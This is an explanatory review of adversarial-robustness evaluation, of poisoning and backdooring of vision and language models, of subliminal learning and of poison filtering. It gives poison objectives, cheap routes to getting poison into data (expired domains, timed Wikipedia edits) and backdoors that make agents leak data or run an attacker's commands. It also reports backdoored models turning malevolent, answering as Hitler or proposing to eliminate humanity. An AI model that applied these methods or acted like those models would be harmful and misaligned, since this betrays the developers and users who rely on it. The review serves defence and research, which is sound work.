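Even in 2025, a defence's survival was often weak evidence of its strength. In the first version of the paper, the best agent on real defences, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, largely because the agents kept calling functions which that version lacked. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, a developer could run such an agent on every new defence before publishing it.

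AI agents have also devised attack algorithms for language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and presents this as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

### What a credible evaluation contains

A credible evaluation starts by stating what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. It should assume that the attacker knows the defence, since secrecy helped little in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The developers then have to attack the whole system, including any detector or cleaning step, using a loss that is low only when the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. If the first attack fails, they should find out why and try another, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout. Publishing the failed attempts lets readers judge how hard the developers tried to break the defence.

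Some results suggest that the attack is at fault, even if the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited.

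The last is the easiest to check, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with any other.

An evaluation of a detector should also report both its true-positive and false-positive rates. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Where attacks are very rare, developers should also report the true-positive rate at the much lower false-positive rate they would need in practice. For perturbations measured by a norm, they can compare the detector's claimed robustness with that of the best classifier at half the distance, as Tramèr did. Results on MNIST alone are not enough, since several detectors that worked on it were useless on CIFAR-10.

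Finally, other people must be able to run the code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many robustness tests use unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. Even a single bug can produce a misleading result. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Carlini, listed in Gwern.net's *'adversarial examples' directory*, fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, a defence that filters adversarial noise out of images. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested from the published descriptions, because the developers had not released the code even when asked.

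## How can poisoned training examples look correct?

Screening inputs doesn't help if an attacker has already corrupted the model through its training data. To do that, the attacker has to get poisoned examples past anyone who checks the data. The examples can pass if they look ordinary and have the correct label. Examples that look wrong can also get through if the checker saw an earlier, clean version or if nobody checked.

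### A patch and a wrong label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and street signs, using training images with a small patch and a false label. Suppose some stop signs have the patch and the label "speed limit". The patch sets them apart from other stop signs, so training can lower the loss most easily by treating the patch as strong evidence for "speed limit". The backdoored networks performed as well as the best ordinary ones on the user's own validation images.

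Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train the network and may never see the training images. Anyone who does see them can spot the false labels without noticing the patch. Correcting the labels also defeats the attack, because the network then learns from those images to ignore the patch.

Attackers often can't control the labels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out that reviewers may label each image by what they see in it. The researchers therefore developed a form of clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has the label a person would give it.

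### Colliding with the target

Their attack aims to make the finished model misclassify one particular image, the target, which the attacker never alters. The attacker starts from an ordinary image b, taken from the class that the model should mistake the target for, and searches for a poison image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target and f gives the network's representation of an image just before the final layer. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the target's, which is why the method is called feature collision. The second term keeps the poison's pixels close to those of b, so that a person will give both images the same label. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, the poison is just a copy of b, and if it is too small, the poison starts to look tampered with.

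Suppose the target is a fish and b is a dog. The poison looks like a dog, so a reviewer correctly labels it "dog", but its representation is almost the same as the fish's. To fit this example, training moves the boundary between the two classes until the poison is on the dog side. The fish lies beside the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network in which they retrained only the last layer, a common way to build a classifier from little data. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image added to 1,800 clean ones. The network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack still worked every time when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255. That is half the limit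 at which participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study detected most altered images.

The score was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, which let it fit every example exactly, including the poison.

The attack also relies on f staying the same during training. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned frog image no longer changed how the network classified the target airplane. Training adjusted the early layers so that the poison's representation moved back among the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed where it was. They needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach a success rate of up to 60%. The blending makes it harder for training to separate the poison from the target, but a reviewer might notice the faint copy.

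### Copying the effect of a wrong label

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target to the training set with the wrong one. Training would then adjust the weights to make the wrong answer more likely. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to get nearly the same adjustment from correctly labelled images. They alter the images, within a perturbation budget, to minimise

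1 − (g_target · g_poison) ÷ (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

Here g_target is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients that the poison images produce with their correct labels. Both are taken with respect to the network's weights. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, which is why the method is called gradient matching.

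A little calculus shows why the direction matters. If g is the gradient of the ordinary training loss and α is the step size, one training step moves the weights by −α · g. The loss on the mislabelled target then changes by approximately

−α × (g · g_target)

This is negative whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Each such step makes the wrong answer for the target a little more likely, even though the target is not in the training set. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, the loss on the mislabelled target keeps falling until it levels off.

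The proof assumes that the alignment lasts throughout training. This is hard to achieve because the attacker computes the poison using one trained network, while a developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights and passes through many other sets of weights. In experiments, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the early stages of training on clean data.

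Gradient matching probably still works when a network is trained from scratch because it uses the weights of every layer. Feature collision matches the output of one layer in one trained network, and a new network will not reproduce that layer exactly. Geiping and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned. They also tried MetaPoison, an earlier method that simulates a few training steps to see how each change to the poison affects the result.

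| Attack | Success on a 6-layer network, budget 32 | Success on ResNet-18, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the training images with a perturbation budget of 8. Computing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

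The attack succeeds less often when the developer's training differs from what the attacker simulated. Developers often shift, crop and flip images at random during training, which cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the same changes while computing the poison. In another test, poison made using ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18 networks but only 8% of the time on VGG11, a different design. Using several designs to make the poison raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

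Geiping and colleagues call their changes nearly imperceptible, but people can often see changes with budgets of 8 and 16 when they look for them. The claim that the labels are correct is much easier to defend. A reviewer who only checks that a picture shows a dog has little reason to study the texture of its fur.

### Getting the poison into the data

These attacks assume that the altered images reach the developer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates how an attacker could ensure this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures at its addresses. The new pictures do not have to look correct, because the people who compiled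 the dataset saw the original ones.

For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M contained expired domains on the day of its release because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any poison. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

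An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions in the list, but can choose domains whose images already have suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model trained on this copy misclassified the image they had chosen 60% of the time.

Wikipedia has a similar gap between what people check and what developers download. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a volunteer removes the edit from the live page moments later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for pretraining language models.

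Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the ten image datasets adopted a check that each download matches the original.

Developers also share smaller datasets for fine-tuning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested an attack on a shared set of worked reasoning examples. The researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, none of which involved the target task. A model trained on the set made the planted mistake in that task 98% of the time. A developer who checked only the examples of that task would have found nothing wrong. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made AI agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time, and that common safeguards missed the attack.

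A developer may also download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and never see any training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. An attacker can also edit a checkpoint directly, without any training, and checking the training data would not reveal such an edit. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network, can give a capable agent a backdoor.

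The trigger can look as ordinary as the poison. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a demonstration in which a model repaired security flaws correctly in every project, but added one extra, harmless line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The researcher had trained it to recognise the project from its file names and coding style, so searching for a suspicious word would find nothing.

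### 250 documents

Before Souly and colleagues' work, researchers usually described pretraining attacks by the share of the data an attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough for an attack, regardless of the amount of clean data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller sizes also on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The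 documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

Perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, was the measure of the attack's success. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size tested, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

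In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share directly by further training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. This time, the poison taught the model to switch from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

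The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success of a backdoor that weakened a model's safeguards.

One plausible reason is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them has little effect on how the model responds to it. It does have some effect, since the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone.

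The backdoors were simple, and the models were much smaller than today's largest. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also did not try to make the documents look correct.

False medical claims are harder to notice, since they can read like any other article. My Privacy Blog's post *Three Clues Your LLM May Be Poisoned* summarises a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, in which replacing 0.001% of a medical model's training tokens with misinformation led it to generate 7% to 11% more harmful medical advice. This attack aims to worsen the model's ordinary answers, so a user could receive bad advice without any trigger.

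### Does the number or the share matter?

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

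The clean data still taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. With too little clean data, the backdoor tended to activate without its trigger, which could reveal it, so the developer's clean data helps an attacker stay hidden.

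More complicated behaviour may need far more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, followed by three further stages of training. With 0.1% poison, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. With 0.01% or 0.0005% poison, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. If the poison percentages are of tokens, the smallest amounts to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish.

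These results do not contradict the earlier finding. The dataset had a fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples fell together, and their effects cannot be separated. The results do show that 250 poisoned examples is not a universal threshold. They also show that an early test can be misleading. With 0.1% poison, the backdoor worked on only 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining but on 22.5% after the next stage, probably because the model first had to learn to act as an agent.

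*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text, which is different from planting a backdoor. In its experiments, sensitivity to poison depended on both the model's size and how far training had progressed. A rule based only on the number of poisoned documents may therefore not hold for this kind of damage.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

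People have poisoned real systems, such as the chatbot Tay and spam filters that learn from incoming mail. But Tay's failure was obvious within hours, so we can learn little from it about attacks designed to stay hidden.

Some recent incidents sound like training-data poisoning but aren't. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and stole login credentials from the computers that ran them. This was an attack on people who build AI systems, but the harm came from ordinary malicious code, not from a model learning from bad data.

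Most of the other well-known cases are demonstrations. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that the makers of PoisonGPT altered an open model, GPT-J, to spread misinformation and put it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to show that people might download it unknowingly. They edited the model's weights and did not poison its training data. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (July 2026) reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Microsoft's ten-neuron backdoor is also a research result. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

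Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, the smaller dataset, they found one match among domains with more than ten images, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed since the dataset's release, but as far as the researchers could tell, most of the changes were too small or innocent to matter. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

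That search covered one attack method on two datasets, with data up to August 2022. It could not have found poisoned text, a tampered checkpoint or an attacker who had owned a domain from the start. Attackers already buy expired domains to spread malware and take over email addresses, so they would have to do little more to poison a dataset this way.

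## Can data with no visible trace of a trait still teach it?

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that contains no recognisable sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. By contrast, a poisoned photograph still contains a perturbation and a poisoned medical article still contains a false claim, which a careful enough reviewer could find.

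### Owls from lists of numbers

The experiment starts with two copies of one model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A program discards every answer that is not a plain list. The researchers then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a GPT-4.1 student chose owls more than 60% of the time. Students trained on a neutral teacher's data chose owls 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

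Harmful traits can pass to a student model in the same way. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, so the trait does not depend only on which numbers appear. The effect also dropped to nearly zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), although that paper's own modified method does work across model families. The effect of an ordinary coded message would not depend on which model is trained on it, so the number lists probably contain something specific to the model that generated them.

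The effect is also inconsistent: on one Qwen model, it worked for only 7 of 18 animals. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they studied simplistic. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since transferred a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in agent tasks, but the results depended on the exact set-up.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher learns its trait in one small training step, d, which is a list of changes to its weights. On any input x, its outputs then change by about J·d, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's new outputs on x, using squared error, its weights move in the direction Jᵀ·J·d.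 Comparing this direction with the teacher's step gives

d · (Jᵀ J d) = ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from what the teacher learned, even if x is unrelated to it. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The effect occurs in a small image classifier, without any language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a version in which the student never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's scores for digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a network ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student on images of random noise to match only the teacher's spare outputs. Over 100 runs, the student correctly classified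 an average of 55.3% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The theorem covers a single step, but this training took nearly 300. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps still pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When they removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, even though the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student learns anything, because J·d can be zero or close to it. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students from the same starting point only on its answers about digits. A small, simple network acquired about 41% of the fault, while convolutional networks, a common design for images, acquired almost none.

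The theorem also does not fully cover the owl experiment, because it assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full numerical outputs. A student trained on number lists gets only the tokens sampled from those outputs.

### How could numbers carry a preference?

One proposed explanation is that some tokens are linked. A language model has more tokens than internal dimensions, so tokens interfere with each other much as concepts do in superposition. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of a few unrelated numbers, and vice versa. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that telling a Qwen model it loved a certain number raised its probability of choosing "cat" from 1% to 90%, without any training. For most animals, the linked numbers were also unusually common in the lists that the teacher for that animal had written.

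Linked tokens cannot fully explain the effect. Zur and colleagues stopped a teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%, which should have removed most linked numbers, but the success rate only fell from 60% to about 28%. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect does not need linked tokens, and traces the signal to the few positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. The links are also hard to measure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) found that one apparent pattern in Qwen models vanished after comparing only numbers of the same token length.

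Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, called log-linearity. They propose that the probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a standing instruction s, is roughly

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and ψ does the same for a prompt and its response. The score of a training example is how much the instruction raises the log-probability of its response:

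score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

Almost any example has a small positive or negative score for "you love owls", whatever its subject. Responses from an owl-loving teacher have a positive score on average, because that teacher produces more of the responses that the instruction makes more likely. Suppose the average is 0.01 and scores typically vary by 1 from list to list. Over 100 lists, the total is about 1, which is too small to distinguish from random variation of about 10. Over 100,000 lists, the total is about 1,000 and the variation only about 316. Because training responds to the total, it can pass on a preference that no single list reveals.

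This account predicts that the teacher need not write the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and kept the pairs that scored highest for a chosen instruction. According to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture about this work, the researchers first removed examples related to the target behaviour and, for the language tests, kept only English text. Students trained on the pairs selected for Spanish still answered in Spanish. The method also works across model families, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this with four unrelated student models. That fits the assumption that different models have a similar ψ, but it also makes it harder to explain why number lists fail to transfer.

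Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied this effect using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's representation to change its behaviour. They computed one for each trait by subtracting the teacher's average representation under a neutral instruction from its average under an instruction such as "you love cats". When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its lists, the lists taught students almost nothing. Adding the vector in place of the instruction produced lists that did teach the preference. Training shifted the student's representation in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

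On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats and also changes its choice of numbers in ways that mean nothing to a person. A student that learns to copy those choices acquires the vector, and with it the preference for cats. The same preference changes the numbers differently in another model, so that model does not acquire the preference by copying the first model's numbers. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, those whose vector changed the original model's preference most also tended to transfer best, with a correlation of 0.75.

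For number lists, this is the best-supported explanation, because Blank and colleagues intervened in both the teacher and the student. It is still incomplete. They saw the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the effect is a product of LoRA.

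### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Training data can also be meaningful and true and still teach something that no example mentions. ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* summarises experiments from December 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned a model on many maths questions and a few personal details marked with a trigger. Each detail, such as a favourite dessert, was harmless and true of many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model behaved normally until the trigger appeared, then answered questions as Hitler.

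The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler of two rules that fit the data. "I am this person" is simpler than a list of unrelated details, and the model has already learned the rest of the biography in pretraining.

In an inductive backdoor, even the trigger is missing from the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on facts about the kind robot from the *Terminator* sequels. When they gave it the year of the first film, in which the same actor plays a killer, it behaved malevolently. A reviewer could not have found the trigger or the behaviour in the training set, because the model inferred both from what it had already learned about the films.

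### Clean data that makes poison work

Developers might expect that mixing suspicious data with plenty of clean data would at least do no harm. Souly and colleagues had found that the amount of clean data made little difference to their backdoors. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. (The name refers to the pseudoscientific belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.)

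Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for users with one particular first name, which served as the trigger. The 5,000 poisoned lists contained no German. A student trained on them alone answered 0% of ordinary questions in German, even when the name appeared. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never otherwise.

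Longer training does not explain this. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers, and one trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists gave them at most 4.0% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

Three other experiments show that the effect does not need a teacher with a hidden trait:

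| Trigger and behaviour | Poison without clean data | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name; answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Name; 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | low |
| Instruction to game the test; misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| White patch; digit read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The persona experiment used 600 examples in which the model calls a bird by a name obsolete since the 19th century. Betley and colleagues had found that such names can make a model talk as if it lived at that time. The clean data was 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with current bird names.

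The third experiment concerns inoculation prompting, a safety method for developers who have to train a model on examples of cheating. They add an instruction that openly asks for cheating, so that the model will not cheat when the instruction is absent. With this instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and training on cheating examples alone barely raised that rate. When cheating examples made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7%, even though the model saw fewer of them. These are the highest rates reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

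In the digit experiment, the poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The researchers tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the error rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

The clean data therefore has to resemble the poison. The German rate fell to 0% when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from every example. This fits an earlier finding that mixing in data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminates ordinary subliminal learning, where there is no trigger and the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones.

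### Two explanations for the same data

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (the name). Let t be the part of the German tendency that the model attributes to the task, and g the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

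n_p · (1 − t − g)² + n_c · t² + a · t² + c · g²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but no trigger and should show no German tendency. The last two are the penalties. The constant c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt and needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

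Take 100 poisoned examples, with a = 1 and c = 10:

| | No clean examples | 99 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of blaming only the task (t = 1, g = 0) | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of blaming only the trigger (t = 0, g = 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Best value of t | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Best value of g | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Without clean data, the best fit links what the student learned to the task of producing number lists, so it does not show in ordinary conversation. Each clean example adds 1 to the penalty for linking it to the task and nothing to the penalty for linking it to the trigger. The best fit therefore shifts to the trigger, a name that can appear in any conversation.

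The general solution is

g = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison exactly. In their own illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, g is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. With unrelated data it stays at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise it above 0.06, which matches the finding that Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists. The constants are illustrative and g is not a percentage of German answers, so the model explains the shape of the results but does not predict their size.

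Measurements inside the students support the explanation. The German instruction shifts the original model's representation by 736 units at one late layer. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the trigger name alone shifted it by 600 units in the same direction. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the name produced a shift of 100 and other names a shift of 51, both too small to change the answers.

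The regression predicts that poison alone will never be enough, but another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. Risky financial advice also made a student misaligned on its own, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Gemma learned the German backdoor in all nine runs that trained all its weights, which suggests that the effect is more than an artifact of LoRA, although six of those runs later lost the backdoor.

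### Judging examples one at a time

A reviewer or LLM judge checking whether a single example is safe is looking for a property that the example may not have. A list of numbers from an owl-loving teacher is an ordinary list of numbers. Someone's favourite dessert is a single fact that becomes part of a portrait only when combined with others. Training reviewers better would not solve this, because the effect comes from the whole training set and from what the model already knows.

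Training a model on a suspicious batch is a more informative test, but it can also wrongly suggest that the batch is safe. A developer who had tried this with the 5,000 German lists would have seen no German and might have approved them. The developer would need to train on the batch together with the data it will be mixed with, then ask the model questions that contain the trigger, which the developer may not know. Some methods examine the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search for prompts that would account for the data, and the prompts it recovered reflected the hidden trait.

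Researchers created all the poisoned data in these experiments, and apart from the GPT-4.1 studies, most of the models were small. But all of the effects can occur without an attacker. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, sometimes combining output from several specialist models. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one specialist has an unwanted trait, that model's subject could act as the trigger and the other specialists' output as the clean data. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the owl study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers such accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

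## Can screening remove poison from training data?

Screening can remove poison that differs from clean data in a way the filter measures. Every filter relies on an assumption about poison, for instance that it contains odd words or has unusual representations. When Draganov and colleagues tried two basic filters on a standard backdoor dataset, both caught every poisoned example. On Phantom Transfer, their own poisoned dataset of ordinary-looking short answers, the same kinds of filter caught at most 6%, even with inside knowledge of the attack.

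### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the patched, mislabelled images of a BadNets attack stand out in the trained network's representations, because the network relies so heavily on the patch. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every example with one particular label and compute its representation r at a layer near the end of the network.
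3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, m, from each one.
4. Find the direction v, of length 1, in which the centred representations vary most. (A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives it.)
5. Give each example the score ((r − m) · v)², which is its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most k examples per label could be poisoned, remove 1.5 × k.
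7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

To see why this works, suppose a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance D from the average clean one. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of

ε × (1 − ε) × D²

along the line between the two averages. If ε is 5% and D is 12, this comes to about 6.8. If each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, that line is clearly the direction of greatest variation. The overall average lies 0.6 from the clean average and 11.4 from the poisoned one, so a clean example scores about 1.4 on average and a poisoned one about 131.

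Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

D² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, D has to be about 11 times σ. At 250 poisoned examples in a million, it has to be about 155 times σ. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but the guarantee becomes much harder to meet as poison becomes rarer.

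The tests of the filter used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images bearing a small mark added to a class of 5,000. In the 16 main runs, the backdoor worked between 74% and 99.9% of the time before filtering. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of these runs. After retraining, the attack success rate in all 16 was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A filter can therefore prevent a backdoor without removing all the poison, as long as too little remains to teach the behaviour.

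The method works only if the poisoned examples are a minority and share a strong feature. It also needs a network that has learned that feature, because the method failed on raw pixels, which vary too much from image to image. The defender also has to guess how much of the data is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines images and text, avoids this guess by ranking examples on several features and using the agreement between the rankings to decide how many to remove.

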